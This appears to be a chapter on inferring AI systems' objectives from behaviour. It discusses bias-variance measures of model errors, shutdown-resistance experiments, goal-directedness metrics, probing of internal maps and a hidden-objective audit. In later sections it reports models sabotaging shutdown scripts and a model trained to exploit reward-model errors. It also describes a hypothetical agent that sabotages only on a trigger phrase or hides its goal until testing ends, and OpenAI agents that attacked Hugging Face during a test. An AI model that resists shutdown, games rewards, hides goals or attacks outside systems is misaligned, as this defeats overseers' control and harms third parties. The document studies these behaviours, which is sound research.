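The score depends on the model, but this doesn't make it subjective. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who uses the same reference point gets the same answer. Similarly, two observers who agree on a utility function and a list of possible actions will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. They can disagree about which utility function to use, but some predict new behaviour much better than others.

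### The case for a fact to find

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain. As Dennett describes his view, a pattern in someone's behaviour is real only if it comes from a hidden process that contains the pattern in pure form. Errors and other disturbances then partly obscure the pattern in the behaviour. Sriraman and colleagues set up their problem the same way, with a clean expert and added noise. On this view, one division of the behaviour into pattern and noise is correct, even if others predict equally well.

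*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a criterion that is closer to Dennett's but more realist, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way. A short program can interpret a thermostat as aiming for 20°C by reading the stored number. To interpret a coin as aiming to catch fraud, a program would need a list matching each toss to a suitable excuse, and that list would be as long as the record of tosses. The criterion therefore gives a principled reason to reject far-fetched interpretations. But it depends on a measure of simplicity, so the choice of language matters again. It is also hard to see how the criterion could reject a reversed interpretation that needs only an extra minus sign.

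For some systems, there clearly is a fact of the kind Fodor wanted. If the claims checker's code orders payment for every claim, and a loose connection scrambles 60% of its orders, then the checks are noise, even if nobody opens the machine and the log fits a deliberate mixture just as well. A large neural network that learned to check 30% of claims may have no separate part that produces the noise. In that case, there may be no answer to whether its objective is to check 30% of claims or to pay every claim, which it often fails to do, except that one description may better predict its behaviour after further training or in a new job.

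## Reading inconsistent failures in language models

A language model that answers a question wrongly may answer it correctly when asked again. If it gave the same wrong answer every time, an observer might suspect that its objective differs from the intended one. An answer that changes from run to run looks more like an accident. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between runs, but they disagree about how to interpret the measurements.

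### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. Small departures add up over a long answer. Even if the most probable token had a 99.9% probability at every step, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would consist entirely of those tokens. One unusual word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

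Developers can set the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token, but some variation remains. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes it to how companies run their servers, for example by storing numbers less precisely and processing several users' requests together. Computers round off after each addition, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the other requests on the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the software picks. *STALE* (2026) adds that companies may implement the same model in different ways.

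When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser, its surroundings may also change between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this source of variation by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same response to the same request.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a consistent system might answer differently from run to run if the question is ambiguous or if the system is indifferent between the answers. As an example of ambiguity, the paper cites an experiment in which models had to solve a series of problems and also allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. But other researchers found that the sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over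 the problems. The paper's example of indifference is a test that forces models to choose which country's citizens to save, so that even a model with no preference must name a country. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

As with the claims checker, the overall rate can be steady while individual results vary. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* ran three models three times each on a set of data-processing tasks. Each model's pass rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, but for two of the models, the results of 21 or 22 tasks changed between runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on another test of agents, 22.5% of model-task combinations had mixed results.

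### The hot mess theory

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether people should expect very capable AI to fail by steadily pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, or by acting in ways that further no goal at all. The paper illustrates the second kind of failure with a hypothetical AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down.

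The idea comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper. He proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and tested this with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The same was true when living creatures, AI models and organisations were each considered separately.

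This is weak evidence because it consists of eleven people's impressions. The survey's explanation of coherence also combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The behaviour of a person with a job, a family and a choir may not fit a simple utility function, even if the person undermines none of the three. Hägele and colleagues therefore looked for something they could measure in a model's answers.

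### Splitting error into bias and variance

They divide a model's error on a question into bias, the part that recurs in every run, and variance, the part that differs from run to run. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Let y be the correct answer, f the answer in one run and m the average of f over all runs. Then

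average of |f − y|² = |m − y|² + average of |f − m|²

where |·|² means the sum of the squares of the entries. The left side is the error, the first term on the right is the squared bias and the last is the variance.

Suppose A is correct. A model that always answers B has m = (0, 1, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 1 + 1 = 2 and its variance is 0. Another model answers A in four of ten runs, B in three and C in three, so m = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0). Its squared bias is

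0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54

Its variance is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the entries of m, because every single answer has a sum of squares of 1:

1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66

The total error is 1.20, and 55% of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. For a set of questions, they calculate it by dividing the total variance by the total error.

A model can score high even when all its wrong answers are the same. If they are all B, and the model is right with probability p, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), so the variance share is p. The last column below gives the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same.

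| Ten answers | Error | Variance share | Wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 A, 6 B | 1.2 | 40% | 100% |
| 4 A, 3 B, 3 C | 1.2 | 55% | 40% |
| 8 A, 2 B | 0.4 | 80% | 100% |

The model in the last row has the highest variance share, although it makes only one kind of mistake. A model that guesses at random has a variance share of only 50%, however many options there are, because its average answer is also far from the correct one. The variance share on a single question is close to 100% only if the model is right nearly every time.

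The score also depends on how the model expresses doubt. If the second model in the example had said in every run that A had a 40% chance of being correct and B and C had 30% each, its squared bias would still be 0.54 but its variance would be zero. Hägele and colleagues asked some of the models for such probabilities so they could express uncertainty. Their main results use a related formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but they report the same general pattern with squared errors.

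### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They did the work in the summer of 2025, so these models are now several generations old. The main tests were:

| Test | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | 5,700 multiple-choice questions on many subjects | The correct option |
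| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems in real software | Code that passes every test |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions about matters such as being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran ten prompts with different worked examples three times each. The variance therefore includes any effect of the examples as well as of random sampling.

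For software problems, each run gives a list of tests passed and failed. If a model's code fails the same two of ten tests in every run, the average squared error per test is 0.2, and all of it is bias. If each test instead fails in a random 20% of runs, the error is still 0.2, but the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, or 80% of the total.

Hägele and colleagues found that the variance share was higher for questions the models reasoned about longer and for software problems on which they took more actions. This might only mean that models are less consistent on harder questions, since they also reason longer about those. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs for each software problem at the median number of actions. The longer runs had a substantially higher variance share, though the two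 halves had similar average accuracy.

By contrast, telling the models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget may give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

Open-ended safety questions have no single correct wording, so the researchers measured only variance for them. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how spread out the lists were. The spread generally increased with the length of reasoning. But this measure can count two ways of explaining the same position as variation, so it is less informative than the software test results.

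### Larger models and toy optimisers

Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on MMLU questions that took little reasoning but a higher share on those that took the most, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 family was an exception on the hardest group of questions. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted the variance share better than model size did.

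Arithmetic could produce this pattern without any change in how models pursue goals. Suppose a small model always gives the wrong answer, B, to a hard question, while a larger one gives the right answer, A, half the time and a still larger one gives it 90% of the time. The variance share rises from 0% to 50% and then 90% because the models get better. On a set of mostly easy questions, the share can instead fall as models improve. If a small model is right 90% of the time on 90 questions and always makes the same mistake on each of the other ten, its variance share is 43%. If a larger model is right 99% of the time on the 90 questions but still makes the same mistakes on the other ten, its share is only 8%, because most of its remaining error comes from those ten.

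Hägele and colleagues also studied a task whose objective they knew exactly. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly taking small steps downhill. They then trained language models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate its steps, using 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. To test a model, they started it at 4,096 points, let it take 2,048 steps from each and recorded where it ended up. The error is mostly bias if the model's end points lie on the same side of the minimum, and mostly variance if they are scattered around it.

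Larger models ended up closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. That is plausible for these models, but unlike in the other experiments, the toy models always took the most probable next token, so the variance is across different starting points rather than repeated runs from the same one. Some of the smallest models also had less variance because they got stuck.

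In the final experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and compared averages of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while the bias didn't change. For the model that answers A, B and C in four, three and three of ten runs, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.66 to 0.066, and the variance share from 55% to 11%. Taking the most common answer would work even better for this model, because over a thousand runs the most common answer would almost certainly be A. But averaging helps much less with actions in the real world, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and try again.

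### Does the score measure incoherence?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the paper and the accompanying blog post, objects to the word "incoherence". It considers a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model scores high for incoherence because nearly all of its error is variance, but it has so little error that the score is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal. A model that gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question once in 2,000 runs would have roughly these figures. By contrast, a broken program that always gives the same answer scores zero for incoherence.

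One author replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested calling what the paper measures "cross-sample error-consistency". The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one long run are related. An agent might make a different plan in each of ten runs but carry out every plan consistently. Any resulting errors would count partly as variance under the paper's score, even though each run was coherent on its own.

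The authors then revised both the paper and the blog post. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models became "more incoherent" as they reasoned for longer. The revised abstract calls the measure "error-incoherence" and says that the models' failures become more incoherent. The original blog post called the results evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of unintended goals. The revised post calls them "a piece of evidence" and acknowledges that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

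The critique also says the paper overemphasises the cases where larger models scored higher, when in most experiments the score fell or stayed the same. An author defended the summary by pointing out that two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the toy optimisers, show a clear increase. But only the third comparison tested language models on ordinary questions, and its results were mixed. The finding about the length of reasoning has much better support, and the revised post calls it the most robust.

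### Are the questions responsible?

Dividing the runs for each question into shorter and longer ones controls for the question's difficulty, but not for everything about the question. One critic suggested that a short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a longer one can justify more of them. For example, if the correct answer is A, a model might answer A four times and B six times when it reasons briefly, but A four times, B three times and C three times when it reasons at length. Its accuracy is 40% in both cases, but the variance share rises from 40% to 55%. This increase would then come from the arguments that the question allows, not from a tendency of models to lose track of their goals.

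This hardly matters for predicting failures, because longer runs would still be less consistent, but it does matter for the claim that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Changing the length deliberately tests that causal claim better, and when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share usually fell a little.

In a later experiment, reported in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without a chain of reasoning. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. The models each answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched.

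| Test and model size | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 8 billion parameters | 51% | 38% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 32 billion | 49% | 30% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond), 8 billion | 77% | 65% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond), 32 billion | 74% | 61% |

Agreement was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. Some of the differences could be due to chance, but ten in the same direction would be very unlikely if reasoning had no effect. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes produced errors on different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems where both modes made at least two errors, agreement was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

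These results don't directly contradict those of Hägele and colleagues. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Althoubi also ignored correct answers, whereas the variance share increases when a model alternates between a correct answer and a single wrong one. Reasoning can therefore both make a model's errors more alike and raise its variance share. But Althoubi's results are evidence against the idea that reasoning in general makes a model's mistakes more scattered.

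### Different failures with the same score

The variance share also combines failures that have little in common. Another critic of the paper describes an agent that reads an important instruction early in a task and loses track of it thousands of tokens later. A second agent never looks for the information it needs, and a third understands the situation but gives the wrong weight to what matters. If each agent deleted a customer's records in some runs and not in others, an observer who looked only at the results would see the same variance in all three cases.

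The critic proposes interventions to tell these failures apart. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the deletion, the agent had probably lost track of it. If the agent behaves correctly when the researcher lets it ask for more information, it probably lacked information before. Only the failures that remain would suggest a problem with the agent's objective. The critic expects few to remain, but this is a guess, since nobody has reported running the experiment on the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected.

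Graham and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguity and indifference instead. They wrote 175 short, clear questions, such as how to respond to a medical emergency, that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They applied Shannon's entropy formula to the share of answers in each group. The entropy H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and log 2, or about 0.69, if they divide evenly between two positions. The exponential of H is the effective number of positions.

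For models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones such as Fable, the average H was 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions produced only one position. Graham and colleagues designed the test to count only obvious contradictions, so these scores do not prove that the models are coherent on harder or less clear questions. But they suggest that ambiguity and indifference cause some of the inconsistency other studies have found.

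Models with narrow extra training did much worse. Researchers make such models to study misalignment, for example by training a model to write insecure code and observing that it also gives harmful answers on other subjects. Narrow training raised H by 0.10 to 0.85, depending on the model. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Another model, which had learned biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's, often claimed to be Hitler, but was equally likely to say the user was Hitler when asked "Who am I?"

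A researcher who counted only the harmful answers might conclude that such a model has acquired a harmful objective. Contradictory answers make that conclusion doubtful, because a model that mentions Hitler in all sorts of contexts could also produce them. Loss of ability may also partly explain the contradictions, since the two least consistent models scored 16 and 20 points lower on a test of school mathematics. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in the models where Graham and colleagues tried it.

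They also reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. They describe the paper as claiming that coherence declines with model size, which overstates its mixed results. Still, if the direction of the trend depends on the measure, the variance share alone can't show that models become less coherent in the ordinary sense.

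### Predicting more capable systems

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are likely to fail inconsistently on complex tasks and less likely to pursue an unintended goal. The critique replies that these experiments can't support predictions about superintelligence. In particular, it argues that the small toy optimisers had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

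An author has defended the extrapolation, arguing that trends in the errors of small models often continue in much larger ones, and that such measurements predict future systems better than thought experiments do. But the best-known of these trends are in the total error in predicting text. The division of that error into bias and variance may not be as predictable, since the results for model size are noisy.

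The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. If a system were picked at random from all those whose state changes over time according to some rule, the probability that it optimises a fixed quantity would be zero. According to the critique, the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training routinely produces them. An author accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work for almost every interesting property. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that steady pursuit of a goal is harder to produce than anything else developers train for.

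### From variable behaviour to an objective

Even a perfect measure of variance would not show that a system lacks an objective. In the inspection game, the claims checker deters fraud by checking 30% of claims at random, and 20% of claims are false. Suppose an observer counts a decision as correct if the checker checks a false claim or passes an honest one. The same squared-error formula then gives an average error of 0.76 and a variance of 0.42, so the variance share is 55%. That is the same share as for the model that answers A, B and C, even though the checker is following the best available policy.

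A program that passed every claim would have an error of 0.40 and no variance. It would look more accurate and more coherent until customers noticed and began to file more false claims. As with goal-directedness, the observer would have to score the monthly check rate instead of single decisions.

Variance can also conceal a harmful objective. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in the same way whenever a certain phrase appears in its prompt, and the phrase appears in 1% of runs. If sabotage is its only failure, 99% of its error on that task counts as variance. According to the critique, the paper ignores systems that deliberately hide their goals. An author replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. That is true if the system acts on its hidden goal in most of the runs that researchers score. If it does so only rarely,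 its errors will look like inconsistency, and if it waits until testing ends, researchers will have no errors to analyse.

A badly specified training goal, on the other hand, should appear as bias. If the answer key used in training says B when the correct answer is A, a model that learns the key perfectly will always answer B. Its squared bias is 2 and its variance is 0. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

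bias = (average behaviour − specified objective) + (specified objective − intended objective)

Better training can reduce the first part but not the second, so they worry that the second part would dominate in very capable models whose training goals are poorly specified. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its training goal. But they believe the tasks they tested had no significant flaws of this kind, so their experiments can't show how much of the error would be bias in a system whose developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

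Consistently wrong answers don't prove that a system has the wrong goal. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of agents based on four models. Consistent agents were usually more accurate, but on the hardest questions they were less accurate. Models gave wrong answers in 52 of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently on a hard question. They most likely lacked the knowledge or skill to answer correctly, rather than having a goal of answering incorrectly. An observer could test this by giving a model the missing facts, which should eliminate errors caused by ignorance.

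## Checking an inferred objective in new situations and inside the system

An objective inferred from behaviour is a hypothesis. To test it, the observer needs a situation in which rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. Looking inside the system also helps.

### Predictions that the rivals do not share

Suppose the observer of the claims checker has three hypotheses left. The program may be deterring fraud as cheaply as possible, holding the investigators' queue at 40 cases, or checking 30% of claims whatever happens. To choose between them, the observer should:

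1. List the rivals, including dull ones such as the fixed rate.
2. Find a situation in which they predict different behaviour.
3. Write down the predictions, and the result that would count against each, before looking.
4. Run enough trials to tell the predictions apart.

With the payoffs from the inspection game, and 100 claims a day, the predicted check rates are:

| Situation | Deter fraud | Hold the queue at 40 | Fixed rate |
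|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Courts raise a caught cheat's loss from 70 to 120 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Investigators close 60 cases a day instead of 30 | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Together, the two changes would distinguish the three hypotheses. The change in the investigators' pace is a version of Powers's test for a controlled variable.

Predictions need to be written down in advance because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. If the check rate fell to 25% after the courts' decision, a supporter of the deterrence hypothesis could argue that the insurer had only half adjusted, and an opponent could call it luck. To prevent this, the observer might decide beforehand to look at 300 claims and count fewer than 75 checks as support for the deterrence hypothesis. Whether the true rate is 20% or 30%, this rule gives the wrong answer less than 3% of the time. Exactly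 60 checks would be about 2,250 times as probable at a rate of 20% as at 30%.

The test compares only the hypotheses on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also implies that some absurd explanations would pass every such test, so the observer still assumes that the program is reasonably competent.

### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

A utility function can predict new choices very well and still fail in a new kind of situation. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes. Most outcomes involved saving a number of people of a given religion or nationality, or a number of animals of a given species. The rest were political policies. For each model and type of outcome, they fitted utilities using a random utility model whose unobserved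 parts are normally distributed.

The fit was tested on 5% of the pairs, which had been held back. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the models' choices in these pairs, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%. The rankings were also sensible in that saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility.

Other researchers have found similar rankings that value people of some nationalities above others, which no developer intended. Such a ranking may be an objective that the model would also pursue elsewhere, or it may describe only how the model answers this kind of question. We can't tell which from the held-back pairs, because they are questions of the same kind.

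Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They entered each model in imaginary competitions to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other.

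Three other language models judged which text in each pair was better, seeing the pair in both orders but not the outcome, and the majority decided. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie and were left out of the results.

A null result could mean that the judges can't detect effort, or that the models always write as well as they can. To check this, the researchers varied the prompt in three other ways.

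| Prompts compared | How often the first one's text won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome v. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong plea for effort v. no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer v. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the highly ranked outcomes produced none. Pairs with a larger gap in utility did no better. The highly ranked outcomes also failed to beat the ordinary prompt. The models had room to improve on that prompt, because the plea for effort had beaten it easily. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

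The plea may have changed the models' style more than their effort. For example, it made the failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But this does little to support the idea that the rankings motivate the models, because the models could evidently write texts that the judges preferred and did not do so for the outcomes they had ranked highly. The harmful outcomes also made a difference, which suggests that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor.

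The fitted utilities therefore work well as an objective for predicting a model's choices between outcomes, but they are useless for predicting the quality of its writing. Zhou and Ackerman infer that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That goes a little far, because some jobs consist of choices much like those in the questionnaire. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Anyone who plans to let a model allocate aid should test it on that task. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

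### Shutdown and the survival hypothesis

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown to complete a simple task. An observer might infer that their objective is to survive.

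In 2025, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a rival hypothesis, that the models were only trying to finish their work. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro fetched maths problems one at a time by running a command. The third problem came with a warning that running the command again would shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it ran the command at once. A model that first tried to save its work or submit early failed, even if it didn't sabotage anything.

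They ran each version 1,000 times. The two middle columns of the table give the behaviour expected from each objective if nothing outweighed it.

| Version | To survive | To finish the task | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | Resist | Resist | 7% |
| Instructions to allow shutdown | Resist | Unclear | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over everything else | Resist | Comply | 100% |
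| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | Resist | Comply | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | Resist | Comply | 100% |

The original experiment could not distinguish a model that aims to survive from one that aims to finish its task, because a model that is switched off can't finish its task. Asking for the shutdown after the task removes that connection, much as Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. Threatening to replace the model gives it more reason to resist shutdown if it aims to survive, but makes no difference to the maths. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs of each.

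The model's written reasoning supports the same explanation. When it did not comply, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In the version with plain instructions to allow shutdown, it also wrote in 89% of these runs that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Another copy of Gemini counted these cases, and people checked a sample.

The researchers acknowledge that these results don't rule out a weak survival goal that instructions outweigh. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of non-compliance is probably below 0.3%, but only for that prompt. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance without eliminating it. The Google DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and found that it, too, worked less well than their own. They concluded that the experiment is so sensitive to wording that it provides little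 evidence about whether models have survival as a goal.

Critics replied that this explanation is not reassuring, because a system with almost any unfinished task has a reason to stay switched on, and an instruction about shutdown prevents only the kind of interference it mentions. One of the researchers answered that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because a developer can also use the prompt to limit it. The two sides disagree mainly about how well such instructions will work in more capable models. A Palisade researcher has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

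### Inability or lack of a goal

To separate inability from lack of a goal, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's results with the results its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The random result is the average result of choosing actions at random. The achievable result is the best result possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

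In one task, the model gets up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

To estimate the achievable result, Everitt and colleagues first had the model estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors of this kind to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

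With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and a perfect one 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. It gains 1.8 cm over random out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. Another model measures so badly that it could average at most 16.6 cm, and its towers do average that. They are lower than the first model's, but its score is 1, so its failures are no evidence that it lacks the goal.

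Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, in the spring of 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the start of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to order but did no better than other models when it also had to decide which tower to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of its abilities.

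The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. But a low score could mean that a model is pursuing another objective alongside the one in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and taking 16 measurements of every block conflicts with that. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it is equally careless on both, the method will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

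The insurer could apply the same idea to the claims checker by having it only label 1,000 old claims as true or false. If the program recognised 90% of the false claims, but its daily checks found fraud no more often than random selection would, the insurer could rule out inability as the reason. Catching fraud might not be the program's objective, or the program might be choosing claims at random to deter fraud.

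### Decoding a model's map

Failure can also come from a mistaken belief. A mouse that runs to the wrong end of a maze may be looking for cheese where it remembers seeing some. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a language model by combining tests of behaviour with measurements of internal activity. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and told it to move one step at a time to a marked square.

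The behavioural tests changed the grid in ways that should not matter to a system that aims for the square. Reflecting the grid, rotating it or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly change the model's performance. The model also collected a key whenever it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only these runs might have concluded that its objective was to collect keys.

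Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict what was in each square of the grid. The probe was right about 70% to 76% of the time, depending on grid size. It was worse at finding walls than at locating the model and the goal. It located those two only roughly, but its guesses were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even in the largest grids.

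The resulting map allows a test that behaviour alone can't provide. Suppose the goal is directly to the right, but the decoded map puts it one row lower. A step down is a mistake on the real grid and a sensible move on the decoded one. The researchers counted how many of the model's mistakes were the best available move on its decoded map:

| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real grid | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
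|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The average for mistakes was 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues infer that an inaccurate map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains a substantial share of them. Some of the matches must be luck, because the model has only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good in an open grid. The explanation also works least well in dense mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes.

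A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity as if the model or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect, so the evidence that the decoded map guides the model's moves is still weak.

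The researchers also knew which goal to look for, because they had put it in the prompt. Finding an unknown objective is much harder.

### A search for a hidden objective

Anthropic set up a search of this harder kind in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than just a set of habits.

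Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to prompt the model into behaviour that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

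Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, and because the unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the training data, the result can't show which mattered more. The exercise was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the training data contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited. When a model acquires an objective by accident, there may be no such documents.

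### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

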